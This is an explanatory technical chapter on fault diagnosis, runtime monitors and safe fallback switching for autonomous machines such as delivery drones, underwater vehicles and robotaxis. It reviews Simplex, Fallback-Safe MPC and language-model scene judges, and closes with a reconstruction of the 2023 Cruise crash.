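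Failures are easier to collect in simulation, where an arm can drop a thousand cups without breaking any. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a probe entirely on simulated runs and used real ones only to calibrate its threshold. It outperformed a probe trained and calibrated on their small set of real runs. This is an attractive way to start for the drone, whose real failures would be crashes. The usual risk is that the simulator leaves out whatever causes a real crash, and the real runs used for calibration can reveal only part of what it leaves out.

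## Finding the cause of an alarm

A monitor can predict that a landing will fail without identifying why, but the right response depends on the cause. Suppose the OOD score for one of the drone's cameras suddenly rises. The cause may be mud on the lens, fog, or a tower crane in view.

| What has gone wrong | Example | Response in flight | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part is broken or blocked | Mud on one lens | Rely on the other camera | Clean the lens |
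| The surroundings have changed | Fog | Slow down or land | Wait for better weather |
| The model is wrong | No cranes in the training images | Keep away from anything unidentified | Retrain the detector |

Retraining on the new images would help with cranes, but with a muddy lens it could make the detector worse. *From Sensors to Silicon* (Darvishi, 2026) describes the same problem in small connected devices that run learned models on their own chips. A model's confidence can drop because of a noisy sensor, an unfamiliar input, malicious software, corrupted hardware or a processor that has slowed down from overheating. These causes need different remedies, and the wrong remedy can make the failure worse even when the alarm was correct.

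### Diagnosis by consistency

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, treats the search for a cause as a problem in logic. The method needs a list of components, some observations, and a description of how each component behaves when it is healthy. It needs no catalogue of known faults. A diagnosis is a set of components with two properties:

- If every component in the set is faulty and every other component is healthy, nothing contradicts the observations.
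- No component can be removed from the set without bringing a contradiction back.

Suppose the drone has four estimates of its speed. Camera 1 gives 8 metres a second, while camera 2, the inertial sensor and the satellite receiver all give 5. Healthy sources should agree, so camera 1 and camera 2 cannot both be healthy. Reiter calls such a group a conflict set. Camera 1 also forms a conflict set with the inertial sensor and another with the satellite receiver. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the sets that contain at least one component from every conflict set, with no unnecessary members. The two diagnoses here are that camera 1 is faulty or that the other three sources all are.

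The second diagnosis counts even though it has more members, because removing any of its three members would leave a conflict unexplained. Reiter's own example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. When both output digits are wrong, there are three diagnoses, one with a single faulty gate and two with a pair of faulty gates.

Engineers can narrow the list by taking another measurement or by ranking the candidates by probability. The lecture slide *Statistically Optimal Configuration Management* credits the ranking to de Kleer and Williams, who developed a similar theory in the same period. It uses Bayes' rule:

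p(s | o) ∝ p(o | s) p(s)

Here s is a possible state of the machine and o is the observation. The term p(o | s) is 1 if s implies o and 0 if s contradicts o; otherwise someone has to estimate it. If each speed source fails on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others, camera 1 fails with a probability of about 0.001. The other three fail together with a probability of 0.000000001, and they would also have to be wrong by the same amount. A shared cause would make this second diagnosis much more likely than calculated.

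NASA put these ideas into a program called Livingstone. In May 1999 it ran on the space probe Deep Space 1 as part of Remote Agent, an experimental system that also planned and carried out the probe's activities. Livingstone diagnosed faults on board, whereas JPL usually left diagnosis to people on the ground. According to another lecture slide, *Mode identification via Consistency-based diagnosis*, each component has a variable for its state, which is either the normal state that the spacecraft last commanded or one of several failure states. For instance, a valve that should be open may be open or stuck shut. Livingstone searched for combinations of states that agreed with the sensor readings, starting with the most likely, and used the same kind of model to choose a recovery.

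Engineers can build such a model for valves and switches because they can specify how a healthy valve behaves. They can't do this for a learned obstacle detector, but they can still compare its output with that of other components, so part of the method also works for learned components.

### Which perception faults can be identified

An autonomous machine's perception system turns sensor data into an account of its surroundings. To see which of its faults engineers can distinguish, they can list the causes against the tests that each should trigger. For the drone, part of the table might look like this:

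| Cause | Camera 1 score high | Camera 2 score high | Cameras report different obstacles | Drone climbs less than commanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on lens 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dirt on lens 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worn rotor | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fog | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dirt on both lenses | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Unfamiliar crane | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The system can tell dirt from fog by comparing camera 1 with camera 2, but not from camera 1's score alone. The comparison fails if a puddle splashes both lenses and both detectors miss the same branches, because the test results then match those for fog. A program that picks the explanation with the fewest faults would choose fog, which is one cause, over two dirty lenses. But one splash can dirty both lenses, so counting them as separate faults makes this explanation look less likely than it is.

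The drone could also test for a smear by turning on the spot. A smear stays in the same place in the image while the scenery moves, so turning would distinguish a smear from a crane. The test would not help much if an even film of grime covered both lenses, because that looks a lot like fog.

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a theory of self-diagnosis in computers with many processors to find an upper bound on the number of faulty modules that a perception system can detect. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) extends this work and defines a system as κ-diagnosable if its test results always identify the active failures when there are at most κ of them. In such a system, no two different sets of up to κ failures can produce the same results. In the drone's table, fog and the crane produce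 the same results, so the drone cannot always identify even a single cause.

The number of failures a system can identify depends on how far engineers can trust a passed test. The strongest assumption is that a comparison between two cameras fails whenever either is wrong. A weaker assumption is that it may pass if both are wrong, as with the two splashed lenses. The weakest is that it may pass even if only one is wrong. For example, a camera with a dirty lens passes the comparison over an empty field because there is no obstacle for it to miss.

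Antonante and colleagues calculated κ for the obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It has three detectors, which use a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and a fourth module that combines their results. Eighteen tests compare the outputs in pairs. κ is 5 under the best assumption, 3 under the middle one and 0 under the weakest. Even 3 is less than it sounds. A detector that misses an obstacle counts as two failures, one in the module and one in its output, so the guarantee covers only one faulty detector at a time. (With κ at 0, a diagnosis may still be right, but nothing guarantees it.)

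They then tested several ways of diagnosing Apollo in a driving simulator, using ten scenes such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. One method looked for the smallest set of failures that explained the failed tests. Another, the factor graph, learned from data how often each test misses a failure or raises a false alarm, then looked for the most probable set of failures. They compared these methods with two simple rules. When a test failed, one rule marked everything the test covered as faulty, and the other marked only the sensor the designers considered less reliable.

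| Accuracy (%) | Identifying all failures | Identifying faulty modules | Detecting that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3 | 83.0 | 76.7 |
| Smallest set of failures | 91.1 | 83.2 | 89.1 |
| Mark the less reliable sensor | 92.4 | 85.6 | 89.1 |
| Mark everything covered | 84.9 | 72.1 | 89.1 |

(The paper's text gives the factor graph's overall accuracy as 96.72%, but in its table that figure covers only the outputs.)

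The factor graph was best overall at identifying failures, but it beat the rule of marking the less reliable sensor by less than one percentage point. It was much worse at detecting that anything was wrong, because it sometimes attributed a failed test to a false alarm. An engineer might therefore use a simple rule to raise the alarm and the factor graph to find the cause. The accuracy figures also overstate how well the methods work, since most possible failures are absent at any given moment. The factor graph found only 67% of the failures that were present, and 85% of the failures it reported were real.

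In another simulated scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so their results agreed and the monitor reported no failure for a few metres. The alarm returned once the radar detected the deer again. In ten repeats with varied light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. Antonante and colleagues leave the choice of response to future work, so the monitor did not stop the car.

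### An underwater vehicle that diagnoses its own thrusters

Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) at Vanderbilt University connected a diagnosis to a response in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*. They simulated an underwater vehicle with four horizontal and two vertical thrusters. Once a second, a small neural network took 13 numbers (the commands to the six thrusters, their measured speeds and the commanded change of heading) and assigned them to one of 22 classes. Each horizontal thruster had one class for severe damage (less than 50% efficiency) and four for milder damage. The vertical thrusters shared one class, and the last class was for a healthy vehicle.

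The response depended on the class:

- For mild damage to a horizontal thruster, the vehicle reduced the opposing thruster to match, so that it would still travel straight.
- For severe damage, it switched off the thruster and its partner and continued with half its horizontal thrust.
- For damage to a vertical thruster, it raised a warning and surfaced if the warning persisted.

A second network helped decide whether to trust each diagnosis. It used conformal p-values, like those for OOD detection, but computed one for every class. Credibility is the p-value of the chosen class, and confidence is one minus the highest p-value of any other class. Suppose "mild damage to thruster 2" has a p-value of 0.60 and the runner-up has 0.05. Credibility is then 0.60 and confidence is 0.95, so the diagnosis looks sound. If the runner-up has 0.55 instead, confidence falls to 0.45, because the readings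 fit two causes almost equally well. If the two p-values are 0.02 and 0.01, confidence is 0.99 but credibility is only 0.02, because the readings resemble none of the known classes. The vehicle accepted a diagnosis if a weighted sum of the two measures exceeded a threshold.

The diagnostic network was about 93% accurate on its validation data. That figure is probably too high, because Stojcsics and colleagues randomly split readings from the same simulated runs between the training and validation sets. On new missions with sharper turns, accuracy fell to 84.05%, and the trust check rejected 12.5% of the diagnoses.

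The paper reports that recall rose from 84.05% to 98.37%, but these two numbers seem to measure different things. The first is the share of all diagnoses that were correct. The other published figures imply that the second is the share of correct diagnoses that the check accepted. On that reading, about 94.5% of accepted diagnoses were correct, which is still a useful gain over 84.05%. The check is also much better than relying on the network's own softmax probability, a method that rejected 81% of all diagnoses at a threshold of 0.99.

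The main test consisted of 60 missions with a damaged horizontal thruster, each run with and without the response. The vehicle failed to finish 27 missions without the response and apparently only six with it. The text attributes the six failures to runs without the response, but they match the table of runs with it. The vehicle took 2.4 seconds on average to respond. With the response, its distance from the planned path, averaged over all the fault classes, fell from 5.75 metres to about 2.0.

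All six remaining failures involved severe damage to a rear thruster. The network correctly identified the damaged thruster, but the response, switching off the rear pair, left the vehicle unable to finish in time.

The study also leaves out many causes that a real vehicle would have to tell apart. All the simulated faults were in the thrusters. The network received no data on the vehicle's movement, so it might miss a propeller that turned at the commanded speed but pushed less water. A strong current could push the vehicle off course without changing any thruster's speed, and none of the network's classes covers that.

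### Adapting a model to the reason it degraded

With a thruster, the remedy follows fairly directly from the diagnosis. When a model's accuracy falls, engineers often retrain it on recent data without asking why. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, argue that the adaptation should depend on the reason. In one of their examples, a sensor malfunction corrupts 80% of the labels in one batch of data. Retraining on that batch would make the model worse than leaving it alone. (The question also arises with test-time adaptation, in which a model updates itself from the inputs it receives in service.)

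They divide self-healing into monitoring, diagnosis, adaptation and testing. The diagnosis assigns a probability to each possible reason, and a policy uses these probabilities to propose actions. Their system, H-LLM, works as follows:

1. A statistical test detects that the data have changed.
2. A large language model receives a summary of the data before and after the change and suggests reasons, such as data-entry errors if an insulin reading is negative.
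3. The language model proposes actions based on those reasons, such as removing impossible values and then retraining.
4. The system tries the actions on recent data and applies the best one only if it does better than leaving the model alone.

In the first experiment, a model predicted diabetes from simulated patient records. Rauba and colleagues changed the relation between the patients' characteristics and the disease and corrupted some of the values. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

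| Method | 5% of values corrupted in 2 columns | 5% in 8 columns | 1% in 3 columns | 20% in 3 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Train a new model | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| H-LLM | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

In another experiment, features in five existing datasets were corrupted by multiplying their values, and the correct labels arrived late. H-LLM detected the corruption and reversed it. In one set of results, its accuracy on poker hands was 0.70, compared with 0.49 for the best alternative, but on airline data it was only 0.56, compared with 0.54.

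These results show that cleaning corrupted data works better than retraining on it. They are weaker evidence that the diagnosis made the difference, because the competing methods could only retrain, update, reuse or keep models, not remove bad values. A fixed rule that deleted extreme values before every retraining might also have done well without any diagnosis. A fairer test would give every method the same actions and the same trial data, then compare actions based on the diagnosis with actions chosen at random. Rauba and colleagues also removed parts of the system in turn (an ablation) and concluded that every stage is essential. This supports their claim, although all of the corruption was simulated and followed patterns that a summary of the data could reveal.

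H-LLM was also worse at identifying corrupted variables when the corruption was smaller and less widespread. The testing stage offers some protection against a wrong diagnosis, but it needs a representative sample of data collected after the change. A company that predicts diabetes may be able to wait for that sample, but a drone flying in fog can't, so H-LLM is better suited to repairing the drone's detector between flights than to making decisions in the air.

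Rauba and colleagues define the optimal diagnosis as the one that leads to the best actions on average, which need not be the true cause. If two causes lead to the same action, it doesn't matter under this definition which one is true. They prove that, under their assumptions about the policy, the optimal diagnosis can put all its probability on one cause. A wrong diagnosis can be just as certain, so low uncertainty is not evidence that the system has found the true cause.

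### Acting before the cause is certain

Fog, two dirty lenses and an unfamiliar crane all make the drone's obstacle detector unreliable. If slowing down and moving away from obstacles is safe in all three cases, the drone can do so before identifying the cause. Similarly, when the underwater vehicle is severely damaged, it switches off the same pair of thrusters whether the cause is a fishing net, a broken blade or a burnt-out motor. It doesn't need to identify the cause to respond, although a technician will need to identify it later.

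When the possible causes of an alarm call for different responses, the most probable cause may be the wrong one to act on. Suppose a drone's camera 1 has a high OOD score and camera 2 looks normal. There is a 95% chance that one lens is dirty and a 5% chance that the drone is entering fog that has only just begun to reach camera 2. Continuing on camera 2 is harmless if the lens is dirty but leads to a crash in fog. On an invented scale, landing has a loss of 10 in either case and a crash has a loss of 1,000. Continuing has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the drone should land even though dirt is far more likely. It should continue only if the probability of fog is below 1%.

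Darvishi proposes a controller for connected devices that receives the probable causes of an alarm and a measure of how uncertain the diagnosis is. It then considers actions such as switching sensors, resetting a chip or moving work to another computer. It can take an action only if the action stays within limits on delay, energy use, the model's output quality and remaining risk. If no action qualifies, the controller does not attempt a recovery. Darvishi accepts that some failures will have no unique diagnosis and that some recoveries will not restore normal performance.

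Waiting for better evidence makes sense for a device that can safely carry on, since a needless reset could interrupt a working sensor. It is less suitable for a drone, which keeps moving towards whatever is ahead. The underwater vehicle has the same weakness because its software responds to an untrusted diagnosis as if the vehicle were healthy. One rejected reading matters little when another arrives a second later, but if a new type of damage produces unfamiliar readings for minutes, the vehicle will do nothing. A safer rule would allow a few rejected diagnoses and then trigger a cautious response.

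That response also has to be safe for every cause that is still plausible. Landing, for example, is a poor response to a camera problem if the drone needs that camera to find clear ground. The shutdown rule on Ariane 5 suited a random hardware fault but not a software fault that both units shared.

The result of a response can also help with the diagnosis. Darvishi's controller keeps observing the device after each recovery attempt instead of assuming that the attempt worked. If the drone restarts a camera and the camera's OOD score stays high, a temporary software fault becomes less likely and dirt or fog more likely. The drone can safely run this test while it hovers with a working second camera, but probably not while it is flying fast between trees.

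## Switching to a safe fallback

A cautious response helps only if the drone can still carry it out when the alarm comes. A drone flying at 15 metres a second can stop in time if it starts braking 40 metres from a wall, but not if it starts at 10 metres. A fallback therefore needs both a safe behaviour and a rule for when to switch to it.

### The Simplex architecture

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, the best-known design of this kind. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to change control software safely while a machine is running. Lui Sha, a co-author, generalised the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). He argued that reliability depends less on having several different versions of a program than on having one simple, reliable core for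 the critical functions.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains this with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove that a fast one is. They let the fast program rearrange a list but prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items. A small program then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

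A flight command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether "tilt 12 degrees left" is the correct command. Simplex instead checks the state that the command would lead to. On the drone, it could work like this:

1. A capable but untrusted controller, perhaps a learned policy, proposes a command.
2. The switching software works out which states the drone could reach before the next check.
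3. If the trusted controller could keep the drone safe from all of those states, the drone carries out the command, even if it is a poor one.
4. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

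The trusted controller also has to work when the untrusted one misbehaves. Sha requires that the trusted controller always run on time and that faults in the untrusted software can't corrupt it. Sharing a computer can violate both requirements, for example if a runaway program takes all the processor time. One remedy is to put the trusted controller on a separate programmable chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it.

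### Recoverable states

Let S be the set of safe states, such as those in which the drone is not touching an obstacle. A state is recoverable if the trusted controller can start from it and keep the drone in S from then on:

R = {x ∈ S : φ(t, x, w) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0 and all w ∈ W}

Here φ(t, x, w) is the state after time t if the trusted controller takes over in state x, and W is the set of disturbances w, such as patterns of gusts, that engineers have decided to allow for. A drone 10 metres from a wall and flying towards it at 15 metres a second is in S, since it hasn't hit anything, but it is not in R. A switching rule must therefore check more than whether the next state is safe, because inertia can make a correction come too late even when every state so far has been safe.

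Keeping a drone safe "from then on" is demanding because hovering is safe only until the battery runs out, so a trusted controller has to land the drone eventually. Engineers can rarely calculate R exactly for a complicated machine, so they use a smaller set that they can prove lies inside R. This causes some unnecessary switches but doesn't make the drone less safe.

In the simple case of braking in front of an obstacle, the distance needed is

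d = vτ + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, τ is the time needed to detect the problem and switch, and a is the deceleration. At 15 metres a second, with half a second to detect and switch and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres. One more second of delay makes it 45 metres. If the obstacle detector can see only 30 metres ahead, a drone with that extra delay must fly no faster than about 11.4 metres a second.

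This formula assumes a constant speed during the delay, but a faulty controller might accelerate. Accelerating at 3 metres per second squared for half a second would raise the speed to 16.5 metres per second and the total distance to about 35 metres. The switching rule therefore has to allow for the worst command the untrusted controller could give.

Physical damage also changes which states are recoverable. If damaged rotors can brake only half as hard, the drone needs 52.5 metres instead of 30. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex may fail after a physical fault because engineers designed the trusted controller for the undamaged machine. The switching software can then hand over control in a state that was recoverable only before the damage.

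### Planning so that a fallback stays available

Simplex intervenes only when the drone is about to leave the recoverable set. Another approach plans normal flight so that a fallback always remains possible. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) applies this approach to a machine whose learned perception may fail. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short way ahead, carries out the first command, then plans again from the new state.

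Fallback-Safe MPC makes two plans each time, one for the task and one for the fallback. The fallback plan may use only measurements that remain available when the learned perception fails, such as readings from the inertial sensor. It has to end in a recovery set X_R, a group of states in which a simple policy π_R can keep the machine safe indefinitely:

f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for all x ∈ X_R and all w ∈ W

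The function f gives the next state, and g(x) stands for the surviving measurements. For the delivery drone, X_R might contain all states in which it has landed in a field, and π_R would simply keep the rotors off. The two plans must also satisfy these conditions:

- The fallback plan stays within the safety limits despite any allowed disturbance and any perception error up to a chosen size.
- It reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps.
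- Both plans begin with the same command.

The fallback stays available because both plans start with the same command. After carrying it out, the drone has completed the first step of both. If an alarm sounds, the drone follows the rest of the fallback plan. If not, it makes two new plans.

In one simulation, Fallback-Safe MPC controlled a drone that had to cross a busy road with safe landing areas on both sides. The drone slowed down and kept the near side within reach until it found a plan that could land on the far side. With a simpler controller, which looked for a landing plan only after perception had failed, the drone came down on the road. The experiment gave Fallback-Safe MPC a perfect monitor, so it tested only the planning.

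For the real monitor, Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to limit missed detections, whereas the OOD thresholds described earlier limited false alarms. Engineers record runs in which perception fails and note the OOD score when each failure begins. As a simplified example, suppose they have 99 such scores and set the monitor to sound an alarm whenever a new score reaches the fifth-lowest. The monitor then misses the start of a new failure at most 5% of the time, provided the new failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

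Sinha and colleagues tested the full system on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to stay near the centre of a runway. The network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and night. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, they ran 900 tests, and the rate of missed detections stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting. With a permitted risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback interrupted would otherwise have failed, and the remaining stops were unnecessary.

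The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The model of the machine's motion is correct, and disturbances stay within known limits.
- Engineers know a recovery set, and a fallback plan exists at the start.
- The surviving measurements are always accurate.
- The recorded failures have the same distribution as those in service.

If the last assumption is false, the guarantee weakens by the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A distance of 0.3 would raise a 5% limit to 35%. Engineers usually can't measure this distance in advance. The recovery set can also stop being safe, for instance if people enter the field.

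### Language models that judge unusual scenes

Even if a drone locates its landing pad precisely, it should not land there if the pad is on fire. Recognising this requires some understanding of what is in the image. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that uses language models for this.

An object detector turns each image into a short description. An embedding model then converts the description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for descriptions that have similar meanings. AESOP compares the new list with those from past flights and raises an alarm if none is similar. It queries a large language model only after an alarm, to decide whether to continue or which of several prepared fallbacks to use.

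The language model takes time to answer, so AESOP plans a route to every prepared fallback and requires all the routes to share their first few steps, enough to cover the longest expected wait. The drone follows the shared part while the language model works, usually slowing down so that it can still reach every fallback. In all 500 simulated scenarios, it reached the fallback that the language model chose. The success rate was 23% for Fallback-Safe MPC, which does not account for the wait, and 15% for a planner that looked for a route only after the danger was known.

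The 100% figure doesn't show that the language model chose well. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual scenes, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. The simulations also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. Queries sent over the internet from the drone's computer took an average of 18.9 seconds with GPT-4 and 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so neither model met that deadline. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also less accurate on the written scenes, at 77% overall compared with 90% for GPT-4. The simulated drone averaged about 2.5 metres a second, and a faster one would need far more room while it waited for an answer.

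*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does most of its slow computation before anything goes wrong. During normal flight, it prompts a vision-language model to point to places such as "empty, horizontal building roofs" in the camera image, and stores their positions. Another model lists dangers that might occur in the area, such as heat or nearby people. An embedding model measures how close a description of a place is to each danger. After an alarm, FORTRESS searches for a path that avoids dangerous places and leads to a stored site. If it finds none, it tries another site.

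The table shows the average times measured in the two studies and how far our drone would fly in each at 15 metres a second.

| Step | When | Time (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP compares a scene with past flights | Continuously | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo judges a scene | After the alarm | 3.1 | 47 |
| GPT-4 judges a scene | After the alarm | 18.9 | 283 |
| FORTRESS finds landing sites | Before the alarm | 5.8 | 87 |
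| FORTRESS lists dangers, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before the alarm | 15.7 | 235 |
| FORTRESS checks a place for danger | After the alarm | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| FORTRESS plans a path | After the alarm | 1.3 | 19 |

FORTRESS is much faster after the alarm, but planning still takes over a second. If the drone flew on at full speed during that time, it would need about 49 metres to stop instead of 30. It could brake while it plans, as long as braking is safe.

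In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe plan to land on a roof more than 90% of the time. A version of AESOP adapted for the test planned paths close to fire engines and rooftop parties. A third method kept four metres away from every object and often found no path. All three found landing sites the same way, so the test mainly compared how well they told dangerous things from harmless ones.

This ability depended heavily on the embedding model. The model that did best on written scenes for boats had a balanced accuracy of 0.97 there, but only 0.73 on data from a real walking robot, where a different model reached 0.90. A team would therefore need test data from its own surroundings to choose between them. Asking a language model directly was less accurate than using the best embedding model in all three test domains. GPT-4o answered in half a second, with a balanced accuracy between 0.61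 and 0.76. The reasoning model o3-mini scored between 0.83 and 0.87 but took 3.2 seconds.

Later work has applied similar methods to drones and ships. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), a language model assesses photographs of possible emergency landing surfaces in a city. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) test a system for ships called Semantic Lookout. Ordinary software draws numbered paths over clear water, and a vision-language model picks one or has the ship hold its position. This restriction stops the model from inventing a path across land, though it can still choose a bad one. On 40 harbour scenes, this approach did better than rules based only on geometry, and models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. The team also ran the whole sequence once on the water, from the alert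 to a person taking over. The run shows that the parts can work together, but a single run can't establish how often they would fail.

### Stopping, continuing or asking a person

When an automated road vehicle can't continue, it should reach a stable state that engineers call the minimal risk condition, which is usually a stop. Stopping removes most of the danger from the vehicle's own speed, but it can create other dangers. Robotaxis, for example, have stopped and blocked traffic. A drone can't simply stop, because hovering uses up the battery and landing needs clear ground.

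In a degraded mode, a system keeps providing some of its service with reduced ability. The underwater vehicle with damaged thrusters did this when it continued with half its horizontal thrust. Slower flight is an especially useful degraded mode because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 7.5 metres a second, our drone needs about 9.4 metres to stop, less than a third of the distance at full speed. If fog limits its view to 12 metres, it could still fly at about 8.7 metres a second. But this is safe only if the drone estimates its remaining abilities correctly, because it will fly too fast if it can see 12 metres but estimates 20.

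A person can judge scenes that no program anticipated, but usually not quickly. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment with highly automated inland vessels that suggests people need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simple situations. In that time, the drone would fly 300 metres. In a survey about merchant ships, people estimated that it could take minutes to respond and understand the situation. Christensen and colleagues also cite a study in which operators did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, which is a problem for companies that hope to have one person watch a whole fleet.

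A remote operator is therefore a poor substitute for an automatic fallback, but the two can work in sequence. Draft rules from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, require an autonomous ship to enter a prepared fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to take control at any time. The ship may not change its voyage plan without approval. Similarly, the drone could slow down or land by itself, then let a person decide whether to continue the delivery.

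### Fallbacks that need the failed part

A fallback is no use if it relies on whatever has just broken. Engineers can check for this by listing what each fallback needs:

| Fallback | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Hover | Inertial sensor, plus satellite positioning or a camera to prevent drifting |
| Return to the depot | Positioning, enough battery charge and working obstacle detection |
| Land at a selected site | Positioning and a clear view of the site |
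| Descend straight down | Inertial sensor and a way to measure height |

If both lenses are muddy, returning to the depot and landing at a selected site become unsafe, but the drone can still hover if its satellite receiver works. If the receiver fails too, the drone can only descend straight down. This needs little equipment, but the drone can't see what is underneath. It would have been safer to land earlier or to fly a route over open ground. The advantage of planning with Fallback-Safe MPC is that it keeps a landing area within reach before the drone needs one.

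FORTRESS has this weakness. It finds landing sites and dangers with cameras and object detectors, so it could handle a burning roof but probably not a smeared lens. In tests on a real drone, it also relied on a motion-capture system in the test area to track the drone's position. AESOP needs an internet connection to reach the larger language models, and the connection may drop on the same street where satellite positioning fails. Sinha and colleagues don't specify what the drone should do if no answer arrives in time. One simple solution is to choose a default fallback that doesn't need a connection, and to do so before sending the question.

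A fallback can depend on faulty data in ways that are hard to find. The Schiaparelli lander fell back on a working radar, but its software used a faulty estimate of the lander's orientation to convert the radar readings into altitude. A list of sensors would have shown the radar as independent. To find such dependencies, engineers have to trace every calculation in the fallback back to its inputs.

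### Repeated switching

A successful fallback can remove the condition that triggered it. Suppose the drone is flying towards a tree at 15 metres a second and the trusted controller takes over at 30 metres. The switch takes 0.1 seconds instead of the 0.5 allowed, so braking begins at 28.5 metres. By the time the drone has slowed to 12 metres a second, it is 20.4 metres from the tree, exactly the distance the formula requires, so the state counts as recoverable again. If the untrusted controller gets control back and still fails to detect the tree, it accelerates, and the trusted controller soon has to take over again.

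Repeated switching can be worse than using either controller alone. It wastes energy and wears out parts, and each switch may cause a jolt if the two controllers command different tilts. Two controllers that are each stable can produce growing oscillations if the software switches between them at the wrong moments. AESOP has a related problem. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered its alarm, the language model's instruction to land anyway was correct. But the keyboard could trigger the same alarm again, and storing earlier answers was left for future work.

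One remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning to normal operation than for leaving it. If the drone needs a spare margin of 10 metres before the untrusted controller can resume, it will brake to a stop six metres from the tree. The drone then has to find a way round the tree before normal flight resumes.

Requiring a minimum time in the fallback also reduces repeated switching. With the 3.6 false alarms an hour from the earlier example, ten seconds of slow flight after each would take up only 1% of the flight time. Engineers can also limit the number of returns to normal operation, for instance by making the drone land after three alarms in ten minutes. Fallback-Safe MPC has no way to switch back to normal operation, which prevents repeated switching but means that a single false alarm ends the delivery.

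Engineers should generally put these delays on the return to normal operation, not on the switch to the fallback. Waiting ten seconds to return makes the parcel slightly late, but at full speed, every second before the fallback begins adds 15 metres to the stopping distance.

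## How fallbacks worked and failed in robotaxi fleets

Much of the public evidence about fallbacks comes from robotaxis, because other drivers see them break down and regulators can demand an explanation. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until 2023. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 3,000 cars in American cities by March 2026. A robotaxi's usual fallback, pulling over and stopping, is simpler than anything the drone can do, but it has still failed.

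### A dangerous way to stop

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car without passengers pulled away from a traffic light next to a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing ahead of both cars against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and knocked her into the Cruise car's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

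| Time | Event | What the Cruise software did |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan cross | Did not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman | Held its speed, then lost track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | Sped up slightly |
| −0.25 | She is directly ahead | Commanded braking and steering to avoid an unidentified obstacle |
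| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h, and a wheel then runs over her | Classified the crash as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops | Began to pull over 0.05 seconds later |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the car's movement | Registered a loss of traction |
| 5.8 | The car is still dragging her | Entered a degraded mode and slowed down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | – |

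The car dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries. According to Exponent, braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the impact.

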